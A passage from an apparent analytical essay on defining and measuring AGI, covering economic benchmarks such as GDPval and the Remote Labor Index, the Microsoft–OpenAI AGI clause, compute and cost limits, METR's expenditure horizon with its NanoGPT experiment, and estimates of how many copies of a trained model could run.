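| Open Philanthropy contest | Tasks | Nearly all | Roughly human cost or less | Included, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Not mentioned |
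| Newman | Economic activity | Over 95% | Cost-effective | Not excluded | Included |

A thousand narrow programs, each built for one of today's occupations, could satisfy a definition that covers only today's work. They would fail Newman's definition, which includes new jobs, as soon as enough new work appeared. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Remote Labor Index* that electronic calculators took over the work of people who did arithmetic for a living, but couldn't do those people's next jobs. However, nobody can test a system on jobs that don't exist, so any verdict under Newman's definition is provisional.

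### Most of the tasks or most of the wages

"Most work" could mean most tasks, jobs, hours or wages, and these measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical business district, for example, workers complete 1,000 pieces of work a week, and each kind of work is a separate occupation.

| Work | Pieces per week | Hours each | Hourly wage | Weekly wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' emails | 600 | 0.1 | $20 | $1,200 |
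| Processing invoices | 250 | 0.2 | $30 | $1,500 |
| Writing legal opinions | 30 | 8 | $75 | $18,000 |
| Repairing heating systems | 100 | 3 | $35 | $10,500 |
| Supervising building projects | 20 | 10 | $60 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | | **$43,200** |

Suppose an AI system outperforms people at the emails, the invoices and the legal opinions. These make up 880 of the 1,000 tasks (88%) and three of the five occupations, but only 350 of the 850 hours people work (41%) and $20,700 of the $43,200 in wages (48%). The system therefore does "most" of the work if we count tasks or occupations, but not hours or wages. If we leave out heating repairs because they are physical, total wages fall to $32,700 and the system does most of the work by wages too, with 63%.

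The date of the prices also matters. A legal opinion in the district costs $600 in wages. If the AI brings the price down to $20, and the prices of the other two products fall in the same proportion, everything the AI produces will be worth $690 a week, or 3% of the new total of $23,190. The better and cheaper the AI gets, the smaller its share of the economy at current prices. A test based on value therefore has to use prices from before the AI arrived.

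Counting completed projects and adding up their value also give different results in practice. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth more in total ($1,180 against $858). Manus, the best agent by either measure, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the possible value ($1,720 of $143,991) because it succeeded mostly on cheap projects.

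### The Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. Much like OpenAI's charter, it also required the systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarises a report by The Information.

The systems only had to be able to generate the profits, not to have earned them already. Waiting for actual profits would have taken years, since OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. Judging in advance whether the systems could generate them would have required forecasting OpenAI's prices, costs and competition.

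Profit is also a poor measure of what a system can do. If a billion people paid $20 a month for a chatbot and OpenAI kept a tenth of that as profit, it would earn $100 billion in just over four years, even if the chatbot couldn't do anyone's job. Two companies with equally good AGI, meanwhile, might undercut each other's prices until neither made much profit. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which a superintelligence solves humanity's problems so thoroughly that nobody needs Microsoft products and capitalism ends.

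The October 2025 agreement left the decision to an expert panel, but OpenAI did not name the panel's members or give its criteria in the announcement. The decision mattered less than before because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. However, Microsoft's exclusive rights still lasted only until AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also received about 27% of OpenAI, worth around $135 billion, so it would profit from AGI as a shareholder whatever the panel decided.

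In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed, but in April they replaced the main provisions that depended on it. Under the terms OpenAI announced, Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which run through 2030, are now capped in total. Dates and a cap now set the limits that depended on AGI in the earlier contract, so the companies don't need a panel of experts to determine when the payments end.

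### GDPval

OpenAI's researchers have also tried to measure economically valuable work directly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, the researchers chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, counting an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks could be done on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses and financial analysts.

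Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, 220 of which are public. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation see the AI's product and the human's without labels and decide which is better. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

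In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 70.9%. This score falls short of the charter's standard of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" for three reasons. It includes ties, which don't count as outperforming humans. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all US wages, so even a perfect score would leave most paid work untested. The tasks also omit much of what people in these occupations do, because Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to others, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

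The instructions are also unusually complete, while employees often get requests that leave out context. In one experiment, the researchers cut these instructions to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

A win rate doesn't translate directly into savings, because someone has to check the AI's work. On the public tasks, a professional's time costs $361 on average, and checking an AI's attempt costs $86. Suppose a professional checks one attempt and redoes the task from scratch if the attempt isn't good enough. If the attempt is good enough with probability w, and the AI itself costs next to nothing, the expected cost is

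*86 + (1 − w) × 361.*

This is less than $361 only if w is greater than 86/361, or 24%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have made the work more expensive. GPT-5, with a win rate of 39.0%, would have cut the cost by about 15%, even though using the model cost hundreds of times less than paying the professional.

This calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losing answers, they rated about 3% catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. But they rated 23% of the losing answers better than the human's. Graders often disagreed, and two human graders gave the same verdict only 71% of the time.

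### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index contains whole projects that clients might buy from a freelancer. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, collected 550 projects, mostly from the freelancers' past work, and kept 240 after checking them. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. They took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and cost a median of $200.

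Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The percentage of projects that pass is called the automation rate. In October 2025 the best rate was 2.5%. Some failures were crude, such as an 8-second video for a client who had ordered 8 minutes. Nearly a fifth of the products had corrupt or unusable files.

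By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Part of the increase comes from better test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* limited the original agents to $30 per project. The limit for the three newest models was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. These models also had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft the way a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety has not yet measured how much the extra money contributes to the increase. Still, $150 is less than the freelancers charged for a typical project.

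Evaluating such work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its scores for earlier models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human evaluators. A bathroom redesign by GPT-5.5 shows why. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the room, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI agents are still bad at operating that kind of software.

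Within a few months, GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, which are both presented as measures of economically valuable work. Length doesn't explain the gap, even though the index's projects are longer. AI does worse on longer GDPval tasks, but its success rate on the index stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. The type of product seems to matter more. GDPval tasks mostly produce documents, while many of the index's projects produce videos, drawings or 3D models. Anyone who cites a score as progress towards "most economically valuable work" should therefore specify the kind of work tested.

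Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to go along with practical usefulness. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could take over a whole digital profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. The index leaves out tutoring, project management and any other work that requires a client or a team, so it would exclude the building supervisor's job in the invented district.

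### Jobs and productivity

If AI could do most economically valuable work, the effects should eventually appear in employment and output figures. Patwardhan and colleagues regard these figures as lagging indicators, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They built GDPval partly to measure what AI can do before companies adopt it.

The effects that economists have found in workplaces are closer to GDPval's figures with checking than to those without. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied about 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve roughly 15% more issues per hour. By comparison, GPT-5 would speed up GDPval tasks by about 12% if a professional checks one attempt and redoes the failures, and would be 90 times as fast without any checking. *Canaries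 in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds had declined in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Both studies predate the models of 2026, so they provide little evidence of what those models could do if companies used them fully.

Newman gives another reason why large gains on tasks can produce small gains overall, which is that AI speeds up only the self-contained parts of a job. If those parts take up 30% of a worker's time and AI makes them instantaneous, the worker still needs the other 70%, so output per hour rises by a factor of at most 1/0.7, or 1.43. Making the AI faster or smarter at those parts would not raise this limit.

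Workers can also move into whatever AI does relatively badly. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) discusses the rise on the Remote Labor Index as a contest between the growth of AI's abilities and the growth of humans' comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage at a task if they give up less by doing it than the AI would, even if the AI is better at everything. For example, if computing power is too scarce for AI to do all the work, employers gain most by using it where AI's lead is largest and hiring people for the rest. Full employment is therefore possible even if AI outperforms humans at most work, so a low unemployment rate doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived.

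### Changing the verdict without changing the system

The main objection to economic definitions is that they measure social conditions as well as the machine's abilities. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and "what societies choose to reward". She also asked why economic value should define general intelligence when it neglects things like care and ethical judgement.

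The invented district supports her point. Suppose a new licensing rule makes lawyers scarcer and raises their wage from $75 to $90 an hour. Legal opinions then account for $21,600 a week, and the AI's share of all wages rises from 48% to 52%, so the system becomes AGI by wage value because of the licensing rule.

Regulation and customers' preferences can also keep a capable system from being deployed, which is a problem for definitions that require deployment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 70% chance that regulation won't derail AGI by 2043, assuming the technical steps succeed. On their reading, a ban on AI doctors could postpone AGI even if the banned system diagnosed patients better than any human. The surveys avoid most of this problem by asking only about feasibility and excluding tasks where people simply want a human. DeepMind's levels do the same by counting a system's potential.

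Defenders of economic definitions can reply that most people care mainly about cost and usefulness. A machine that writes perfect legal opinions for $10,000 each won't replace a lawyer who charges $600, and a government preparing for unemployment needs to know that. This is a good argument for including cost in the definition, but a weaker one for including adoption. The same government would also want to know if AI could already do the work and only a law or a habit stood in the way, because a law can change in a week.

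Adoption is still some evidence of ability. Newman thinks regulation and entrenched interests could slow the spread of AI without indicating slow progress towards AGI, as long as they don't obstruct AI development itself. He treats inertia as a partial exception, because a capable new employee learns how a company works and adapts to it. If companies have to reorganise before they can use an AI, the AI may not be very flexible yet.

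Some dangers depend little on an AI's cost or usefulness. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish threats from AI doing ordinary work on a huge scale from threats that require one exceptional act, such as designing a virus to wipe out humanity. No one is paid to design such a virus, and an attacker would need to design it only once. A system that could do this for $10 million but was too expensive for everything else would fail every cost-limited definition in the table.

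## Compute and cost per task

Ngo deliberately left compute out of his definition of t-AGI, so a system too expensive to meet any of the cost-limited definitions could still be a t-AGI. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he suggests that a principled measure would be the fraction of the world's compute that a task needs. But he expects the hard part to be doing a task at all, and thinks a system that can do it will almost always need only a negligible fraction.

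### Watts, FLOP and dollars

Ngo's expectation easily holds for the 50,000-token legal opinion, which takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP to write. An AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would finish it in ten seconds. If the world has ten million such chips, all of them together would need a millionth of a second.

But a negligible fraction of the world's compute can still be expensive. A system that ran on 1,000 of these chips for an eight-hour day would use a ten-thousandth of the total. If a chip costs $2 an hour, the opinion would cost $16,000, while a lawyer on $75 an hour would earn $600 for the same day. The world's chips could run only 10,000 such systems at a time. Ngo's fraction is therefore a sensible limit for a task that has to be done only once, such as finding a cure for a disease, but far too high for deciding whether a machine could replace lawyers.

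One commenter wanted to extend Ngo's notation to (t,n)/(w,h), in which n humans working for time t compete with a system that draws w watts and runs for time h. Ngo replied that he was more interested in FLOP, because almost all of the world's watts can't be converted into FLOP. He expected the difference between many FLOP per second for a short time and fewer for a long time to matter at some point, but in 2023 he didn't think it was crucial. The commenter doubted that this would remain true for very long.

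A limit in FLOP does not restrict how fast the computation runs. The legal opinion requires 10¹⁶ FLOP whether it takes ten seconds on one of the chips above or nearly three hours on a computer that performs 10¹² FLOP per second. The commenter's two numbers determine both the running time and the energy. A chip that draws 700 watts for ten seconds uses about 2 watt-hours.

These limits also become easier to meet at different rates. More efficient chips make a limit in watts easier to meet, but a limit in FLOP gets easier only with a better algorithm or a better model. A limit in dollars gets easier for all of these reasons, and also when AI companies undercut each other. A system that fails a $20 limit today might therefore pass next year without any change to the model. To estimate how much algorithms alone had improved, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked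 only at open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They recommend that evaluators publish what a benchmark costs to run and take that price into account.

### Formulas for intelligence

Some theorists left compute out long before Ngo did. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is

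*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can do nothing except play chess.

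The formula has no term for compute. The environment waits for each move, so an agent that thinks for a billion years before acting scores as well as one that makes the same move immediately. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

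Legg and Hutter quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. They argue that including resource limits in a definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them. If they aren't, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

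The rat example is a good argument about the ordinary meaning of "intelligent". The claim that resource limits are superfluous is less convincing for a test. Every real system has some limit, but testers still have to choose one, and a system can pass under one limit and fail under a stricter one. Legg and Hutter observe that an agent could eventually solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of possible solutions, which might not take much intelligence. Their formula penalises this only when the failed attempts lose reward in the environment, so it doesn't penalise an agent that tries a trillion moves in a simulation between two turns.

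For a practical test, they suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts the running time of the program that describes the environment. This measure would still leave out the agent's own compute. But they regard efficiency as a key goal of AI research, and their formula gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from little data.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. He measures a system's optimisation power by how rare its results are. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the system achieves, that is 10 bits of optimisation, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. By this definition, a system that achieves the same 10 bits with a tenth of the compute is ten times as intelligent. Joscha Bach's complaint about models that need vast computing power for simple queries fits this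 definition well.

A definition of AGI that uses a ratio also needs a minimum standard of work. A system that achieves 10 bits for $1 has a much better ratio than one that achieves 30 bits for $100, but perhaps only the more expensive one can write a usable legal opinion.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) divides by information. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weight he gives to each task, a task contributes

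*skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)*

to the system's score. Priors are the relevant information that the system has before it starts to practise the task, and experience is the new relevant information it receives while practising. Chollet measures both as fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is higher when the test situations differ more from the practice situations.

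Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of the same difficulty, and both start with 20% of the information. System A needs another 20% from practice, and system B needs another 60%. The denominators of their scores are 0.4 and 0.8, so A scores twice as high. If A performed a trillion times as many operations on that information as B, the scores would stay the same.

Chollet counts information because developers can otherwise "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, even if the system can't cope with anything new. Developers can also raise skill with compute, by letting a system search through more possible answers. His formula doesn't correct for that, so on compute he is closer to Legg and Hutter than to Yudkowsky.

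### Are longer tasks getting more expensive?

METR's time horizons are one way to check Ngo's expectation that capable systems will be cheap. METR tries to measure the best each model can do, so it keeps spending on tokens until performance levels off. In December 2025 Toby Ord argued that this could make the trend misleading. Over seven years, parameters in leading models had grown about 4,000-fold and tokens per task about 100,000-fold. By the 2N rule, that is about 400 million times as much compute per task, while horizons had grown a few thousand-fold, from seconds to hours. Better chips and algorithms had made up some of the difference, but few people had asked how much.

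Ord proposed tracking a model's "hourly" cost, which is the cost of using it on a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If horizons triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same if the cost per task also triples, but it triples if the cost per task rises ninefold. The comparison is with human labour, which cost at least $120 an hour in METR's data.

Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reaches at different budgets. Each curve rises steeply and then flattens, so a model's hourly cost is lowest somewhere in the middle and much higher near its limit. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 where its curve levelled off. o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 where its curve levelled off, at tasks of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on 2-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons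 also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that the trend toward longer horizons depended partly on unsustainable spending, in which case practical use would fall further and further behind that trend. He warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an expensive model.

A 2026 reply used METR's data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it took the successful runs on tasks near the model's 50% horizon and divided the token cost by the cost of human labour on the same tasks. For leading models, the typical ratio was about 3%, and it did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

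The reply's main objection to Ord is that his method divides the price of a long task by the length of a shorter one. A model's horizon comes from a curve fitted to all its results, so successes on tasks much longer than the horizon push it up. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of between one and two hours, because part of that horizon came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. But when it succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. According to the reply, Ord's method overstates the hourly cost by a factor of between 9 and 64, depending on the model.

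The reply also measured how fast horizons would grow if nobody spent more than a set share of the human cost. For a task of length t, the chance of an affordable success is

*P(success) × P(cost is under the limit, given success)*

and the affordable horizon is the longest t at which this is at least 50%. With limits of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost, and with no limit, the doubling time was always between 3.0 and 3.3 months. The tighter limits excluded some models, but enough recent ones remained to show the same trend.

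This is good evidence for Ngo's view, at least on METR's kind of task. The evidence has a bias, because models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length. The costs are also estimates, since most of the data gives only total tokens, and input and output tokens have different prices. But these problems could hide a rising trend only if they grew with each new model, and counting failed runs didn't show a rising trend either.

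Automating these tasks would save less than the 97% that the 3% figure suggests, because failed runs and checking also cost money. At $120 an hour, a 2-hour task costs $240 when a professional does it, and a successful run costs about $7. If the model fails half the time and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success costs about $14. Checking would add $57 per run if it took the same share of the professional's cost as it did on GDPval. Compute would then be a small part of the total cost, and improving the model's reliability would save much more than lowering its price.

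### The expenditure horizon

METR's time-horizon tasks have a pass mark, and spending more after reaching it achieves nothing. Many research problems have no pass mark, because a program can always run a little faster or a model predict a little better. A comparison between AI and humans on these problems therefore depends on how much each spends. In July 2026, METR pointed to two older benchmarks as examples, RE-Bench (2024), which consists of AI research problems, and PaperBench (2025). In both, AI agents did better than humans at low budgets and worse at high ones. Those results describe the models of 2024 and early 2025, but METR thought the pattern still held in 2026.

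METR's new measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which the two sides draw level. Let A(x) be the improvement that an agent achieves by spending x dollars on tokens and experiments, and H(x) the improvement that the same money buys in human work. The expenditure horizon is the x at which

*A(x) = H(x).*

One measure is the budget at which an AI agent and humans achieve equal improvements. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it humans do. The measure uses the size of each improvement, which contains more information than a pass or a fail. It also makes the budget explicit, whereas METR notes that its time horizon doesn't fully specify how much either side may spend on tokens, experiments or calendar time.

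Suppose humans achieve a 1% improvement for every $2,500 spent, and a hypothetical agent achieves an improvement of 0.024 × √x per cent for x dollars spent. At $3,600, the agent reaches 0.024 × 60 = 1.44% and the humans reach 3,600/2,500 = 1.44%, so the expenditure horizon is $3,600.

Spending that much on the agent would be a mistake, though, because after the first $900, which buys a 0.72% improvement, each further dollar buys more from humans. Humans would charge $1,800 for the same improvement, so the agent saves $900, only a quarter of its expenditure horizon. METR considered reporting this "cost saving" instead, because it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better, but found the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate. The calculation assumes that humans can still make progress at their original rate after the agent has finished, which would be wrong if the agent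 had already made the easiest improvements.

### The NanoGPT experiment

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The hardware is fixed at eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the model has to reach a fixed standard in predicting text it hasn't seen. Contestants can change almost everything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

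To estimate the labor cost of human improvements, METR interviewed two contestants about six of their records. The six took about 140 hours and brought a total improvement of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussions around it. The model's estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for work that left no trace in the code. One contestant had spent 40 hours on a small change that the model estimated at about 7. After raising the estimates to match the interviews, METR settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

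This price stayed surprisingly steady while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which is why METR could draw the human curve as a straight line. The earliest records cost much less, around $200 per 1%, because contestants were mostly importing known techniques. METR may have underestimated the later price, since it couldn't count the time people spent discussing ideas or the research behind papers they had read. It also left out the contestants' computing costs. The two people it interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing and had set about 25 records between them, so including these costs would raise the human price by less than a tenth.

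The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, and many of them were probably wasteful. Training times vary from run to run, and an agent can mistake a lucky run for progress, so METR ran every solution that seemed faster at least 40 more times.

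The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these repeats, so both had an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5% (1.3 seconds), and GPT-5.5 improved by about 1%. By then, humans had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest, so METR concluded that agents working alone had hardly affected its progress.

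The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, but those ideas accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed gain and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected idea switched off part of the training when the model had almost reached the target, which helps only in this contest. The maintainer described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models than typical human contributions. He did like GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, which it had found by measuring where the training program lost time. The published horizons include the rejected ideas, so they are somewhat too high as a measure of useful work.

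They also depend heavily on the price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the price of human progress tenfold makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. It also changes the order of the models, since GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lower price. The $14,400 is more than METR let any agent spend, so that figure assumes Opus 4.8 would have made little further progress with a larger budget.

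METR lists several other limits. The method needs a problem with a single score that improves fairly regularly, and much of AI research isn't like that. If a developer has already trained its model on the problem, the result won't show how the model does on new ones, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains on NanoGPT. Earlier work by other agents shortens the horizon by using up improvements that an agent could have found, and record 78 already included some of this work. Starting from an older record would avoid this, but the model may then have seen the later records in its training data, a problem METR found when it tried record 12.

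An expenditure horizon exists only if agents' returns to spending diminish faster than humans'. If agents outperform humans at every budget, there is no horizon. METR notes that if agents did so across frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

### Newer models and human teams

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the experiment left out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which were available by then. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers these models on a different version of the contest, in which agents try to improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. It reports how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each model closed. The 24-hour figures in this table follow from the records it lists:

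| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed in the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 28% | 34% | 3.4 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the best model METR tested. Nobody has estimated how much it costs humans to make progress on this version, so these results can't be converted into expenditure horizons. But they suggest that METR's figures of $0 to $3,300 soon became too low for the best models.

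The budget matters here too. After a day, Fable 5 was only slightly ahead of Opus 5, and most of its final lead came from running three times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was clearly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol after 24 hours, but Sol finished ahead after running for nearly twice as many days. Results also varied with the harness, with the Chinese model Kimi K3 closing 52% of the gap in one and 46% in another.

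All of these comparisons are between an agent working alone and humans working alone, but most researchers now work with AI. METR expects people working with AI to outperform both if they use it sensibly, although it cites evidence from 2025 that people can also do worse with AI than without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model, either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, this saved about $540 of each person's time. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the difference between the two models and not the full value of either.

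### When the budget changes the verdict

In METR's NanoGPT results, Ngo's decision to leave out compute makes little difference. His definition sets no limit on the agent's spending, so only its final result counts. Opus 4.8 reached a 1.5% improvement, which would take a human about 25 hours at METR's price of $2,500 per 1%, so on this task it beats a human who has less time than that. If both have the same budget, the human catches up at $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of human work. The two results are close because Opus 4.8 had made most of its progress by that point.

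If human progress instead costs $1,000 per 1%, a person would match the same runs' 1.5% in 10 hours, but with equal budgets the curves cross at $120, or 48 minutes of work. Human work is so cheap at this rate that people overtake the agent before it has spent enough to make much progress. Ignoring the budget would overstate the agent's t by a factor of more than twelve.

A definition can safely leave out compute when a system meets the human standard for a small fraction of what a human would charge, as models do on the METR tasks they can solve, or when it would fail at any price. The omission changes the result when the tester's budget is large enough for the system to pass but the user's is not. In the invented contest over employment contracts, the system passed with $20 per question and failed with $1. The extra $19 would matter little to a law firm, but it would be too much for a free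 advice website with a million questions a month, so the system fails for that website's purposes.

The right budget for a test depends on what the test is meant to decide. An employer who wants to know whether AI can replace a worker should set the budget no higher than the worker's pay minus the cost of checking the AI's work. A government worried about a single catastrophic act, such as the design of a virus, should set it at whatever an attacker could afford. In that case, a test with a small budget can be falsely reassuring, because the newer models in METR's experiment were still improving by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, at least into the thousands of dollars. METR stopped at $10,000, and an attacker with $10 million could double that almost ten times.

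## The number of copies

A budget can be spent on running many copies of a system at once instead of one long run, but most definitions of AGI don't mention copies. If a system does a day's legal work as well as most lawyers and its owner can run ten copies, it adds the equivalent of one small law firm to the economy. Ten million copies would add about 7% to the full-time workforce of the United States, which was around 135 million people in 2024, and more if the copies also worked at night. The system would get the same score on a test of ability in either case, but the number of copies matters to anyone who worries about unemployment or about AI overpowering humanity.

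### From a training run to a number of copies

A developer that has just trained a model must have had enough chips to train it, so the simplest estimate asks how many copies the same amount of arithmetic could run. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating one token takes about 2N. The training compute would therefore generate

*6ND / 2N = 3D*

tokens. If each copy writes r tokens per second, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, the number of copies that could run for a year is

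*3D / (r × 31.5 million).*

Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 45 trillion tokens (3D). At 10 tokens per second, each copy writes 315 million tokens in a year, so the training compute could run about 143,000 copies for a year. The model's size doesn't affect this number, because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same chips could run about 520,000 copies at once, because they did all that computation in 100 days instead of a year.

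Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 this way, using 10 trillion training tokens and a 115-day training run. He expected ten times as many copies with each new generation. That follows if developers keep to about 20 training tokens per parameter. A hundredfold increase in training compute then allows ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and the number of copies depends only on the data.

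The formula overestimates the number of copies because it assumes chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it. A chip can process many training tokens together, but a model writes one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes chips running models do only 5% to 30% of the arithmetic they are capable of. The formula also leaves out the compute used for reading. An agent that checks a contract against a thousand pages of case law has to process all of them, and long texts take more compute per token than short ones.

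Other omissions make the count too low. Developers now train models partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the successes, which takes compute that 6ND doesn't include. They can also run more copies by training a smaller model to imitate the first, or by using chips that they didn't need for training.

### Estimates from 2022 to 2025

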